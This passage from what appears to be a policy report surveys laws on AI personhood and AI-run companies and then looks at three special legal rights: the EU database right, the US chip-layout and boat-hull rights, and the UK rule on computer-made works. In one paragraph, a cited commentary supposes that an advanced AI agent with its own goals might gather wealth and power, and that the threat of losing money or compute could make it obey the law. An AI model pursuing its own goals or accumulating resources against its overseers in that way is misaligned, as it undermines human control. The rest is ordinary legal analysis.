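The bill then stalled until August, when the governing party revived the committee debate (Ybarra, 2026, in *Senado*). La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026) reports that specialists disagreed about the bill at the hearings. Ricardo Nissen, a company lawyer, said that it would enshrine cheating (ANDigital, *Drástica advertencia por la nueva Ley General de Sociedades*, 2026). In late September EFE still described it as a bill, and there were no reports of the committee adopting amendments. If Congress passes it unchanged, it will take effect 180 days after publication.

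The *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, a separate bill in the lower house (the Cámara de Diputados), would modernise the existing companies law instead of repealing it. It also covers automated companies and DAOs, but according to its summary it would set rules on human responsibility and safeguards for third parties, the areas where the government's bill is weakest.

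### What have American states banned?

Legislators in 12 American states have introduced bills against AI personhood since 2022, according to AI Frontiers' September 2026 commentary *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. Idaho passed the first in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee has since become the fourth state to pass one.

AI was a minor concern in the early laws. Idaho's HB 720, which Tammy Nichols introduced before ChatGPT's release, denies legal personhood to animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment as well as to AI. Public debate then focused mostly on environmentalism and animal rights, because campaigners had asked courts and legislatures to recognise rivers and chimpanzees as persons.

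Newer bills focus on AI and go into more detail. Ohio's House Bill 469 would deny AI systems "the status of person or any form of legal personhood" (quoted in Ehrett 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*). It also declares that the law shall not consider them conscious or self-aware. Bills in Missouri and Wisconsin contain similar declarations. AI Frontiers reports that these newer bills list things an AI can't do, including marry, own property, hold corporate office and bear responsibility for harm. The commentary says Wisconsin's AB 959 "would have" barred AI systems from holding any legal rights or responsibilities, which suggests that the bill has failed.

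The laws have little immediate effect because AI systems currently have no legal rights or duties. They mainly stop judges from recognising AI as a person in future. Ehrett notes that Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, has discussed whether AI might one day have rights such as freedom of speech. But New York's courts refused to treat chimpanzees as persons, partly because chimpanzees can't bear legal duties, and American courts have shown no sign of being more willing to recognise software as a person.

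### Companies run by AI

According to AI Frontiers, the bans on AI personhood don't address whether something that isn't a legal person can run a company. An owner in Idaho could therefore argue that a company managed by software is lawful, because the company is the legal person and the software has no rights of its own. Idaho's company law might still require a human manager.

The newer bills would close part of this gap by barring AI from corporate office. A company could get around that by appointing a human who approves whatever the software decides. It could also register in another state, since American courts usually apply the law of the state of registration to a company's internal affairs. If Delaware let AI agents manage companies, Ohio might find it hard to keep those companies out of its market without a law aimed at out-of-state firms.

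The bans may also fail to block one route to AI rights that worries their supporters. In the *Garcia* case, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment "protects speech, not just human speakers". Ehrett suggests that treating a chatbot's output as its company's protected speech may be the most straightforward path to AI personhood in practice. A law that denies the chatbot personhood doesn't obviously prevent this argument, because the company is already a legal person.

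### Are the bans premature?

Many sponsors give religious reasons. Ohio's Thaddeus Claggett relies on the doctrine that only humans are made in the image of God, and told reporters that a donkey's ability to speak "does not make the donkey a human". His argument is a reason to deny AI systems human rights, but it has less to do with whether an agent should be able to hold a deposit to cover the damage it does.

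Ehrett's practical reasons are more relevant to liability. He fears that AI personhood would shield developers from claims, entrench their political power, and encourage people to replace human relationships with artificial ones. He would treat AI as a tool and apply ordinary product liability law.

The AI Frontiers commentary accepts that personhood could reduce human accountability or help a dangerous AI gather wealth and power, and it doubts that today's language models should have it. But it argues that a limited status might one day help hold advanced agents accountable. An agent with its own goals would need money or computing power to pursue them, so a court's threat to take these away could give it a reason to obey the law. The commentary also objects to legislatures declaring that AI isn't conscious while scientists still disagree about whether it could be. It prefers narrower laws,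 such as a ban on AI voting or on marriage between humans and AI, and small trials of different kinds of legal status.

The objection about consciousness is convincing. A state can decide who can own property without settling whether AI systems are conscious. The warning that bans could lock in a mistake is weaker, because a ban restricts judges much more than future legislators. A legislature that later wants to give AI agents a limited status can repeal or amend the ban, although repeal may be politically difficult.

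The bans would change almost nothing for the purchasing agent's victims, because a subsidiary can shield the firm from liability even if the AI isn't a legal person. Kentucky's proposed law is more relevant because it addresses liability shields, but it deals with criminal liability, and the victims' claims are civil.

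## What did Europe's special right in databases achieve?

Nobody can yet measure what a legal status for AI agents would achieve, but the EU's sui generis right in databases has a record of nearly three decades. The right is still in force, although the European Commission evaluated it in 2005 and 2018 and both times found no proven effect on the number of databases Europe produces.

### Why did the EU create a new right?

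A database can be expensive to compile but cost almost nothing to copy. In the early 1990s, European countries differed in how much they protected databases from copying. British and Irish courts gave copyright to a compilation if enough labour had gone into it, a standard known as "sweat of the brow". Most continental countries protected a compilation only if it was an intellectual creation, which ruled out works such as an alphabetical list of companies.

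The Commission wanted one set of rules and wanted Europe to catch up with the United States. When it proposed the law in 1992, Europe produced 15% of commercial CD-ROM titles and the United States 56%, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (2018). Within Europe, Britain held about half of the market for online database services, according to *A drafting history and general overview of the Database Directive*. Britain also had a low threshold for protection, but its large share is not clear evidence that stronger rights lead to more databases. British publishers could also sell to the whole English-speaking world, which would have helped them under any rule.

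*Directive 96/9/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1996), usually called the Database Directive, applied the stricter continental copyright standard throughout the EU and created a new right for databases that took investment but no creativity to make. According to the preamble, investment in modern information systems "will not take place" in Europe without stable and uniform protection for database makers. The preamble also described a gap in copyright that let someone copy a database's contents electronically and rearrange them without infringing any copyright in the original arrangement.

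### What does the right cover?

To qualify for the right, the maker of a database must show a substantial investment of money, time or effort in obtaining, verifying or presenting its contents. The maker can then stop others from extracting or re-using all or a substantial part of the contents. The right requires no registration or fee.

Suppose a publisher spends €200,000 collecting the details of 50,000 restaurants. A competitor that copies 30,000 of them infringes the right, even if it sorts them by cuisine instead of city. A lawful user may copy five, and the publisher's contract can't forbid it. A competitor may also visit the restaurants, compile its own list and sell it, because the right doesn't give anyone ownership of the facts.

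The right lasts 15 years, counted from the start of the year after the maker finishes the database or first publishes it. A substantial change that amounts to a substantial new investment qualifies the database for a new term. Critics therefore worry that a continually updated database may never lose protection.

The directive doesn't define how much investment is substantial, and some national courts have required very little. Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted €4,000. Courts also disagree about how much a competitor has to copy before it has taken a substantial part, and their thresholds range from 20% to 50% of the database.

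### Fixture lists and horse races

Four rulings by the European Court of Justice on 9 November 2004 set the most important limit on the right. All four were about sports data that betting companies had used without a licence. The court's press release, *Judgment of the Court* (2004), summarises them.

In three of the cases, Fixtures Marketing, which licensed the fixture lists of the top English and Scottish leagues, sued companies that ran football pools in Finland, Sweden and Greece. The lists covered about 2,000 matches a season. The court held that "obtaining" data means seeking out and collecting material that already exists, so the cost of creating the data doesn't count. A league decides when its own matches take place, so it has nothing to seek out, and it can check and present the list with little extra effort. The database right therefore didn't protect the fixture lists.

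In the fourth case, the British Horseracing Board sued the bookmaker William Hill for showing race details on its betting website. The board spent about £4 million a year on its database, according to *The British Horseracing Board Ltd and Others v William Hill Organization Ltd*. Nobody disputed that the right protected the database as a whole. But the board had spent its resources on deciding when and where races took place and which horses ran, which again counted as creating data. The details William Hill took were therefore not a substantial part of the database. William Hill copied more details for every race, but these small extracts could never add up to the whole database.

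The distinction makes economic sense. A football league must draw up a fixture list to hold a season, so it needs no extra incentive to produce one. It is also the only source of the list, so a right would have let it control information that no competitor could collect independently. The rulings removed the right where it would have done the most harm and the least good, while publishers who gather information from outside sources kept it.

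The boundary can still be hard to draw. Football Dataco, which sells data on English football, also records goals, cards and substitutions as they happen. It claimed to spend about £600,000 a season on this, according to Managing IP's *CJEU gives guidance on database jurisdiction in Sportradar ruling*. An English court later decided that this recording counted as obtaining data. The football authorities can therefore have a right in a database of goalscorers, but not in a fixture list.

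### The 2005 evaluation

The directive requires the European Commission to report on the right every three years, starting around the end of 2000. The first evaluation, the Commission's *DG Internal Market and Services Working Paper* (2005), appeared five years late. It relied on an online survey of the European database industry, with a sample of 101, and on the Gale Directory of Databases, the largest directory of its kind.

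The directory listed 3,092 databases from the EU in 1998, the year the directive took effect. The number rose to 4,085 in 2001 and fell to 3,095 in 2004. Between 2002 and 2004, Europe's share of the databases in the directory dropped from 33% to 24%, while the American share rose from 62% to 72%. The United States had no such right, although Congress had considered several bills to create one.

The Commission concluded that the right "has had no proven impact on the production of databases". In one passage it went further, writing that the right "appears to have had the opposite effect" to the growth in America. The figures don't support that stronger claim. European entries fell after most member states had adopted the directive, but many other things changed in those years, including the collapse of the dot-com boom. The right may have worsened the fall, reduced it or had no effect.

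The industry's answers were much more favourable. Most respondents believed the right had increased legal certainty, cut the cost of protecting databases and created business opportunities. Publishers called it crucial. However, the survey went only to the industry the right was supposed to help. Owners can also benefit from a right that leads to no new databases, for instance by charging more for existing ones.

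The Commission set out four options: repeal the whole directive, withdraw only the new right, amend it, or change nothing. It expected "considerable resistance" from the industry to the first two. According to EDRi's *Evaluation of EU rules on databases*, the Commission still wanted more evidence that the right was useful and invited comments until March 2006. It then left the right unchanged and did not publish another evaluation for 12 years.

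### How strong was the evidence in 2018?

The second evaluation was more thorough. It drew on a supporting study by Cambridge University, the University of Nottingham, the Joint Institute for Innovation Policy and Technopolis (Technopolis Group, *Study in Support of the Evaluation of the Database Directive*, 2018). The Commission also ran a public consultation between May and August 2017.

| Evidence | Size | Main weakness |
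|---|---|---|
| Gale Directory | European and American entries up to 2013 | Covers only the databases that the directory lists |
| Public consultation | 113 responses | No consumer groups, national governments or regulators replied |
| Online survey | 171 responses, from 105 makers or users and 66 experts | Respondents chose whether to take part |
| Interviews | 19, lasting about an hour each | The researchers had approached more than 60 experts |
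| Workshop | 27 people from 25 organisations | 15 participants had also answered the consultation |

Some of the percentages are based on very few respondents. All six transport organisations in the consultation thought the right made it harder to re-use data, but they had submitted identical answers. The research and education sector had nine respondents.

The evaluators acknowledged these problems but kept using the Gale Directory because neither the researchers nor the industry could suggest anything better. Owners don't have to register a database to gain protection, so, unlike with registered rights in boat hulls, there is no official count of how many rely on the right. The directory's counts also reflect changes in technology. European entries rose sharply between 2004 and 2008, which the Commission linked to publishers moving their databases online, and fell again after 2011.

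### What did the 2018 evaluation find?

In 2013 the directory listed 4,684 databases from Europe and 14,604 from the United States, or about 32 European databases for every 100 American ones. The shares for 2004 imply a ratio of about 33 to 100, so Europe had stopped falling behind but had not caught up. The American lead shows that a large database industry can grow without a special right, but not how many databases Europe would have produced without one.

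Answers about the right's effect on investment depended on the question. In the public consultation, 50.8% of database owners agreed that the right had encouraged investment in advanced information processing or stimulated the production of databases, but only 67 owners took part, so at most 34 agreed. Among all respondents, slightly more disagreed than agreed. In the online survey, which covered makers' own decisions, most makers said that the directive had not influenced them to invest in collecting data, setting up a database or checking its contents. The survey question is better because owners know more about their own budgets than about a law's effect on a whole industry.

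The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC* (2018) repeats the earlier verdict that the right has "no proven impact" on the overall production of databases, and extends it to the competitiveness of the European industry. The full evaluation adds "a note of caution" because the evidence was limited. COMMUNIA's *Database Directive Study* (2018), a commentary by a group that campaigns for the public domain, quotes the supporting study's description of the right's effectiveness as "unproven and still highly contested". These findings do not prove that the right had no effect, because data like these would probably not reveal an effect of a few per cent.

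The special right had a small effect partly because owners already had other protection. In the consultation, 72.1% said they relied on contracts always or in most cases, compared with 57.6% for the special right. Many also used passwords and other technical barriers. The evaluators thought these methods, especially contracts, might already give makers enough reason to invest. Users worried more about prices and contract terms than about the restrictions in the directive.

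A contract can even give the owner more control than the right does. In a 2015 case between the airline Ryanair and a price-comparison website, the Court of Justice held that the directive's guarantees for users don't apply to a database that the directive doesn't protect. The owner of such a database can therefore forbid customers from copying even a few entries, if national contract law allows it.

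But a contract binds only the people who agree to it. If a customer leaks a database, or a rival copies it from a website without accepting any terms, the owner may have no contract to enforce. Owners at the workshop valued the right mainly for these cases. In 2013, for example, the Court of Justice applied it against a website that forwarded its visitors' searches to a Dutch second-hand car site and displayed the results. This benefit is real, but it comes after the database is built. The evaluators found that owners mostly used the right in disputes and seldom when negotiating licences.

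The costs also seem to have been modest. About half of the makers in the survey reported no administrative costs, and no users reported high costs from the right. In the consultation, however, 63.5% of users with an opinion thought the costs outweighed the benefits. Some of the clearest problems arose when public authorities used the right to stop people from re-using census, map and traffic data. Taxpayers had already paid for these databases, so there was little investment to encourage. In 2019, the EU barred public bodies from using the right in this way.

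The directive's main success was harmonising national laws. Every member state adopted it, and the old national systems gradually disappeared. The clearest achievement was the common copyright standard, which is separate from the directive's special right. The special right also gave member states shared definitions, although their courts still differ on what counts as "substantial".

### Who has a right in data from a machine?

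The drafters of the directive had publishers and CD-ROMs in mind. Twenty years later, cars, factory robots and household appliances were producing far more data than publishers. Under the 2004 rulings, most of this machine data seemed to fall outside the right, because a company that makes data as a by-product of its main business has created it rather than obtained it.

In 2010, however, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that a motorway company had a right in its database of toll data. The vehicles were on the road whether or not anyone recorded them, so the company had obtained existing facts and then paid to process them. The same argument could apply to sensor readings of a car's speed or an engine's temperature. If courts accepted it widely, a carmaker might be able to withhold data that an independent garage needs for repairs.

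The European Commission announced a review of the directive in 2021. Its *Study to Support an Impact Assessment* (2022), by outside researchers, found that the directive did not yet seem to be a serious obstacle to sharing machine-generated data. The researchers were more worried that companies would use the legal uncertainty to claim extra protection as the data became more valuable. They compared several reforms, including excluding this data from the right, extending the right to cover it, and replacing the right with a weaker rule against unfair uses. Excluding the data would make the law clearer, and manufacturers might produce it without further encouragement. But the researchers had little hard evidence and relied mainly on other studies and the opinions of people they consulted.

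The Data Act, which the EU adopted in 2023 and which has mostly applied since September 2025, excludes some data from the database right. The act lets users of connected products, such as cars and smart appliances, obtain the data that these products generate and share it with others. Under Article 43, the database right does not apply to data obtained from or generated by a connected product that the act covers. A carmaker therefore can't use the right to keep a driver's data from a repair garage. *Sui Generis Database Protection and Data-Sharing Obligations* (Pashaeva, 2026) examines the effect on the sports industry and concludes that producers have less power to deny access to such non-personal data.

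Article 43 leaves some doubts. Many databases combine sensor readings with information from other sources, and their owners may still claim a right in that other information. Courts will also have to decide which devices the act covers.

Further reform of the database right doesn't seem close. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* describes a plan to merge several other data laws into the Data Act. The plan does not appear to reopen the core rules on access to data from connected products, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. In September 2026 the Commission also opened a copyright consultation covering AI, online piracy, payments to performers and producers, and scientific research, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). The research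 topic might touch on databases, but the database right is not a separate topic.

### Why did the EU keep a right with no proven benefit?

In 2018 the European Commission called reform "largely disproportionate" to what it could achieve and to the few problems the right was causing. The Commission also noted that many of those affected still valued the right and that the shared rules prevented a return to different national systems.

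Shared rules are a good reason to keep the directive, but a weaker reason to keep the special right. The EU could have withdrawn the right and kept the common copyright standard, which was one of the options in 2005. Some countries might then have protected databases through their own unfair competition laws, which the EU has not harmonised. That would have been a drawback, though nobody has estimated how large.

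The right also causes few problems, partly because the 2004 rulings left it with so little to cover and because contracts matter more in practice. Those same facts limit its benefits. They justify leaving the right alone if reform would be expensive, but they don't show that creating it was worthwhile.

The best reason for keeping the right is that it protects owners against people who have no contract with them. A narrower rule might provide most of that protection. The Court of Justice moved toward such a rule in 2021, in a dispute between two Latvian companies over job advertisements, by asking whether the copying threatened the maker's chance of recovering its investment. The 2022 study considered adding a similar test to the directive but warned that an imprecise version would create new uncertainty.

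Inertia probably explains much of the rest. Legislators created the right in 1996 based on a prediction that it would encourage investment. By 2018 the burden of proof had moved to critics, and the Commission wanted "a stronger case" before changing anything. Among the consultation's respondents who named their sector, publishers were the largest group, and every publisher who answered the question said that the right had stimulated production. Publishers would know what they stood to lose from repeal. People who might have built new services from the copied data are harder to identify, and some may not know that the right affects them.

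The duty to report every three years did little to counter this. About nine reports should have appeared by now, but the European Commission's *EU copyright law* page lists only the two evaluations. Missing a report had no consequence, because the right continues until the EU repeals it. Delaware's draft would avoid part of this problem, because supporters of the new company form would presumably have to persuade legislators again after the 30-month trial.

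## How much were special rights in chip layouts, boat hulls and computer-made works used?

The EU's database right has no register, so nobody can count its users. The American special rights in chip layouts and boat hulls are easier to study because owners have to register them. The U.S. Copyright Office registered seven chip layouts and seven boat designs in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, out of 415,780 registrations of all kinds (*Annual Report FY 2025*). Britain has a special copyright rule for works that a computer makes without a human author. It requires no registration, but courts have hardly ever applied it since Parliament passed it in 1988.

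### The 1984 chip act

A computer chip is a stack of patterned layers of metal, semiconductor and insulating material. In the early 1980s, a company could spend years and millions of dollars designing these patterns. A rival could buy the chip, strip it down, photograph each layer and make a copy for a small fraction of the cost. Patents rarely helped, because most layouts took a lot of work but no invention. Copyright didn't help much either, since it generally doesn't protect the functional parts of a useful object.

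Congress responded with the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984, which created a right in "mask works", the patterns that make up a chip's layers. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Federal Statutory Protection for Mask Works* explains that this right is separate from copyright, although the same office administers it. The owner can stop others from reproducing the layout and from importing or distributing chips that contain it. The right covers only original layouts, not familiar industry designs. It also excludes layouts when there are only a few ways to make a chip do the same job.

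Protection begins when the owner registers the layout or first sells the chip, whichever comes first, and lasts ten years. An owner who doesn't register within two years of the first sale loses protection. To register a chip already on sale, the owner must send a form, a fee, four sample chips and images of every layer, but can withhold some images to protect trade secrets.

The act lets competitors copy a chip's layout to study how the chip works, and then use what they learn in their own original layout. Congress expected an honest reverse engineer to have a "paper trail" of the work involved. Because reverse engineering is allowed, the right stops only fairly direct copying, and a competitor willing to spend enough on its own design can usually avoid infringing it.

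Few owners have gone to court. In the best-known case, the chip designer Brooktree sued Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) for copying a memory cell. AMD produced extensive design records, but many of them covered designs its engineers had abandoned before arriving at one very like Brooktree's. In 1992 a federal appeals court upheld a jury award of about $25 million, which also covered patent infringement. In 2005 another appeals court upheld a verdict for Altera, a maker of programmable chips, against Clear Logic, which sold cheaper substitutes. The two rulings show that the right can be worth a lot to an owner who has registered.

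### How many chip layouts did companies register?

In fiscal 2006, the U.S. Copyright Office received applications for 322 chip layouts and registered 349, including some left over from the year before. The number has since fallen to nearly zero.

| Year | Chip layouts registered |
|---|---|
| 2006 | 349 |
| 2012 | 203 |
| 2013 | 279 |
| 2014 | 84 |
| 2015 | 28 |
| 2016 | 25 |
| 2017 | 27 |
| 2018 | 156 |
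| 2019 | 20 |
| 2020 | 28 |
| 2021 | 33 |
| 2022 | 41 |
| 2023 | 16 |
| 2024 | 2 |
| 2025 | 7 |

The figures for 2012 to 2019 come from a law firm's count, Sheppard Mullin's *Protecting Semiconductor Chip Design Under The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act Of 1984* (2023), and are approximate at best. Its ten yearly figures add up to 855, but it gives a total of only 646 for a longer period. It also shows no registrations in 2020, whereas the corrected table in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Annual Report fiscal 2020* shows 28. According to a footnote, the office corrected that year's total to include chip layouts, so the firm may have used an earlier version.

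Even the official figures probably overstate recent demand. The U.S. Copyright Office registered 33 layouts in 2021 but collected only $1,500 in fees for them, enough for ten applications at $150 each. Its *Annual Report 2022* records 41 registrations and $300 in fees, enough for two. The likely reason is a backlog from the pandemic. The office's building closed in March 2020, and for months staff could not examine applications that came with physical material. From 2021 to 2025, the office registered 99 layouts, but the fees would cover only about 23 applications, or fewer than five a year.

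### The treaty that never took effect

The chip act generally protected foreign companies' layouts only if their own countries protected American ones or if they sold the chip in the United States before selling it elsewhere. This put pressure on other governments to protect layouts too. Japan passed a chip law in 1985, and a 1986 European Community directive required member states to do the same.

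In 1989 a diplomatic conference in Washington adopted a treaty meant to spread this protection worldwide. The Washington Treaty needed five countries to ratify or join it, but only Egypt, Saint Lucia, and Bosnia and Herzegovina did, so it never entered into force. The United States and Japan, then the largest chip producers, refused to sign. Their objections included the treaty's minimum term of eight years and a rule that let governments license a layout without the owner's consent.

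The countries with the most chips to protect thought the treaty too weak, so its failure is poor evidence that nobody wanted the right. In 1994 the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property adopted most of the treaty's text, with a ten-year minimum term and stricter rules. WTO members therefore have to protect chip layouts even though the original treaty has no force.

### Why do chipmakers hardly use the right?

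One explanation is that copying became too difficult. Advanced chips now have billions of transistors and dozens of layers, with features far too small to see with an ordinary microscope. A copied layout also works only in a factory whose manufacturing process closely matches the original factory's. By the time a copyist had solved these problems, the designer might be selling a newer chip.

This probably explains much of the long decline, but it doesn't fit the year-to-year figures very well. Companies registered 279 layouts in 2013, when chips were already far harder to copy than in 1984. Registrations then fell by 90% in two years, which is too fast for a change in technology to explain. A few large companies may have changed their registration habits. AMD alone registered 191 layouts between 1990 and 2001, according to Sheppard Mullin.

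Another explanation is that the right deters copying so well that owners rarely have to enforce it. After the Brooktree verdict, anyone planning to copy a chip knew what it could cost. The first two years of protection are also automatic, so a copyist can't assume that a new chip is safe to copy because it is unregistered.

But the act stops protecting an unregistered layout after two years. Since almost nobody registers now, almost every older chip is unprotected, including simple car and appliance chips that may sell for decades. If the right were the main thing deterring copyists, they should have started copying these chips, and owners should have rushed to register new ones. There is little sign of such copying, and owners have not rushed to register. Deterrence may have mattered in the 1990s, but it can't explain much today.

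A third view is that chipmakers never needed the right, because they already had patents, trade secrets, contracts with factories and a head start over any copyist. Congress also relied heavily on the industry's own accounts of how much copying occurred. However, companies were still registering hundreds of layouts a year more than two decades after the act. That suggests they saw some value in the right, though perhaps not much, because an application is cheap and a legal department may file one out of habit.

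It is hard to tell whether the chip-layout right prevented much copying in its early years, when copying was easiest. The best test would compare countries with and without a chip law, but the main chip-producing countries adopted similar laws within a few years of each other. There seems to be no official evaluation of whether the American act reduced copying. Robert Kastenmeier, the congressman who led the work on the act, used the experience to propose a test for future special rights.

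### Boat hulls

A builder of fibreglass boats first makes a full-size model called a plug, then forms a mould around it and uses the mould to produce hulls. A copyist can skip the design work by buying a finished boat and using it as the plug, a practice the trade calls "hull splashing". The U.S. Copyright Office's *Protection for Fashion Design* (2006) quotes a congressional committee's report that designing a new line of boats could cost as much as $500,000. The committee also worried that buyers might not know that a boat was a copy or that it lacked the structural qualities of the original.

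Some states banned the practice, but in 1989 the Supreme Court struck down Florida's ban in *Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft Boats*. It held that Congress had left such designs free for anyone to copy and that the states could not overrule that choice.

Federal law offered boatbuilders only partial protection. Copyright covers the design of a useful object only if its artistic features can be separated from its function, which excludes most hulls. A builder could apply for a design patent, which protects an object's appearance, but had to show that the design was new and not obvious, and the process could take years. Trademark law protects a shape only if buyers associate it with a particular maker.

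Congress filled the gap with the Vessel Hull Design Protection Act of 1998. It protects an original hull design for ten years, but only if the design exists in an actual hull. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Registration of Vessel Designs* adds that the owner must apply to register a design within two years of making it public. Boats on public display or sale should carry a notice of protection. An owner can't have both this right and a design patent on the same hull.

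Members of Congress had repeatedly proposed a general law on industrial designs since 1914. The hull act is written like one, except that it defines a "useful article" as a vessel hull. Congress could extend the act to another industry by changing that definition. Fashion designers asked for this in 2006, with a shorter term of three years. The Copyright Office helped with the drafting but had seen only anecdotes about the harm from copied clothes, and wanted figures before supporting the change. Congress did not pass the bill.

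### What did the 2003 evaluation conclude?

The hull act was originally due to expire after two years and required a joint evaluation by the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office, according to *New Vessel Hull Design Protection Act* (1998). But in 1999 Congress made the act permanent without waiting for the evaluation, and gave the two offices until November 2003 to report.

Congress required the offices to examine how far the act had suppressed copying, how much builders used the register, whether the act had encouraged new designs and how it had affected prices, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2003). These were good questions because they separated use of the register from the act's effects and included the cost to buyers.

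The offices delivered their report, *The Vessel Hull Design Protection Act: Overview and Analysis*, to Congress on 3 November 2003 (U.S. Copyright Office's *NewsNet Issue 209* (2003)). They concluded that they needed more time to judge the act's effect on the industry, according to *Update on Vessel Hull Design Protection Act* (Fryer, 2005). This was reasonable after five years, but by then the act had no expiry date to make Congress reconsider it. There seems to have been no second evaluation. Delaware's proposed trial of companies run by AI agents would face the same risk if legislators made the new form permanent before the final report.

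William Fryer, a law professor who testified at the hearing for the evaluation, counted 95 registrations by March 2005, though it is unclear whether the count began in 1998 or 2003. Several major companies used the act regularly. Others may not have heard of it, or were unsure what kind of drawings to submit. Some also feared that the drawings would reveal too much to copyists, because the Copyright Office publishes them online.

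Fryer found no reported court cases and took this as a possible sign of success, since builders might have learned not to copy hulls. But there would also be no cases if builders thought the right was too weak to enforce. An evaluator could have distinguished these explanations by asking builders how often they had found copies of their boats before and after 1998.

### Did fixing the hull act increase its use?

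Some evidence suggests that the boat-hull right was weak. The 1998 act defined a hull to include the deck, so someone could copy a hull, fit a different deck and argue that the overall design was different. PDB Magazine's *President Bush signs vessel-design act* (2008) reports that this definition and later court opinions had made infringement difficult to prove.

Owners could also lose protection by missing the deadline to register. The Maverick Boat Company applied too late to register one of its designs, corrected some minor mistakes in the boat, and registered the revised version. When it sued two companies over similar boats, the court held that only substantial changes could qualify for a new registration, and it cancelled Maverick's, according to MarineLink's *Case re Vessel Hull Design Registration*.

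Congress fixed the problem with decks in the *Vessel Hull Design Protection Amendments of 2008*, which let owners protect a hull, a deck or a combination of the two. But this did not lead to wide use. The Copyright Office registered 19 boat designs in fiscal 2020, 58 in 2021 and 16 in 2022. It registered 32 in 2023, according to its *Annual Report 2023*. It then registered 11 in 2024 and seven in 2025, for an average of about 24 a year over the six years.

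Comparing these figures with the hundreds of thousands of books, songs and photographs on the copyright register would be misleading, because the industry launches far fewer boats and many of them reuse an older hull. Twenty-four registrations would be respectable if builders brought out 100 original hulls a year and poor if they brought out 1,000, but nobody seems to have published the actual number. Builders may also prefer design patents, which now last 15 years and can cover other parts of a boat.

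The special rights in boat designs and chip layouts at least cost little to keep. In fiscal 2025, owners paid $5,500 in fees for boat designs and $1,050 for chip layouts, out of about $40 million that the Copyright Office collected. Both rights cover only fairly direct copying, so they probably do little harm to competitors. A special status for AI agents could be a greater burden even if few people used it, because courts, suppliers and accident victims would have to deal with each new entity.

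### Britain's rule for computer-made works

Of the three rights, the one in computer-made works is closest to the problem of AI agents, because it determines which person the law credits with something a machine produced. When the government presented its copyright bill to the House of Lords in 1987, the minister Lord Young said it was the first copyright legislation anywhere to deal specifically with the arrival of artificial intelligence.

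Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 applies to a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work that a computer generates without a human author. It treats whoever made the "arrangements necessary" for producing the work as its author. Copyright in such a work lasts 50 years from the end of the year the computer made it, whereas ordinary copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years.

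The main case is *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), in which Nova accused two rivals of copying its video game based on pool. The judge held that the author of the images shown on screen during play was the man who had designed the game's appearance and written the program, because the player had contributed no artistic skill. Nova still lost, since the rivals had not copied enough of the game to infringe its copyright.

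This reasoning is hard to apply to a language model. Suppose the purchasing agent writes a report comparing 20 suppliers. The developer trained the model, but it didn't design the report or know about the suppliers. The firm chose the task and supplied the information, so it probably has the better claim to have made the arrangements. But the firm's contribution might have been one sentence of instructions, and no court has decided whether that is enough.

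More fundamentally, section 9(3) may protect almost nothing, because a work must be original to get copyright. In 2023 the Court of Appeal confirmed that an original work must be the author's own intellectual creation. If a human made the creative choices, the work has a human author and doesn't need section 9(3). If nobody made any, it is hard to see how the work could be original. Parliament may instead have meant computer-made works to have a looser test of originality, but the act doesn't set one out.

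As with databases, owners have other ways to protect what they care about, which makes most lawsuits over this uncertainty unnecessary. Developers' terms of service often give the customer whatever rights exist in the output. A company that uses AI to produce a song or a video can also own copyright in the recording or film, which doesn't have to meet the same test of originality.

### Two reviews with different starting points

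The government first reviewed the rule in a consultation from October 2021 to January 2022. It considered keeping section 9(3), repealing it, or replacing it with a narrower right. In June 2022 it decided to change nothing, because AI was still at an early stage and the government had no evidence that the protection was harmful.

It asked again in a much larger consultation that ran from December 2024 to February 2025. This drew 11,520 responses, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*, though the public argument was mainly about whether developers could train AI on copyright works without permission. The consultation found section 9(3) uncertain and little used, as Mondaq's *UK government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed* reports. (Mondaq also states that no other country has such a rule, but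 Ireland, India and New Zealand have similar ones.)

The UK Government published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* on 18 March 2026. The government will keep the section under review but would prefer to remove it to encourage and protect human creativity, according to *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*. Works that people made with AI's help would probably still be eligible for ordinary copyright after repeal.

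The government kept the rule in 2022 because nobody had shown that it did harm, but leaned towards repeal in 2026 because few people had shown that they relied on it. The evidence had changed less than the burden of proof, which had moved from the rule's critics to its supporters. Requiring evidence of reliance is more sensible for a rule that gives people exclusive rights, since every such right restricts what everyone else can do. But low use also makes repeal less urgent, because an unused rule restricts very little.

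The government has not yet acted, and section 9(3) remains in force. Osborne Clarke's *Opted out* (2026) notes that the March report made no concrete decisions and that the government planned to gather more information on computer-made works. In an October letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), a committee chair complained that the government had yet to say what regulatory action it would take on AI and copyright. She asked about several promised reviews but didn't mention section 9(3).

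### What did the US Copyright Office decide about AI?

The United States has no equivalent of section 9(3). In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded in the second part of its report on copyright and AI that courts can decide under existing law whether works made with generative AI qualify for copyright, and that Congress doesn't need to change the law. It also found that nobody had made the case for a new special right in AI-generated material.

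Under the office's approach, a person owns copyright in whatever they contributed, which could include a drawing that remains visible in the AI's output or a creative selection and arrangement of AI-generated images. Writing a prompt is generally not enough, because users of current systems don't control enough of the result. Anything the AI produced without enough human input is free for everyone to use.

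The courts have supported the basic rule. In March 2025, a federal appeals court unanimously upheld the office's refusal to register an image that Stephen Thaler said his AI system had created on its own. *Allen v. Perlmutter* is a harder case because the plaintiff says he shaped the image through extensive prompting.

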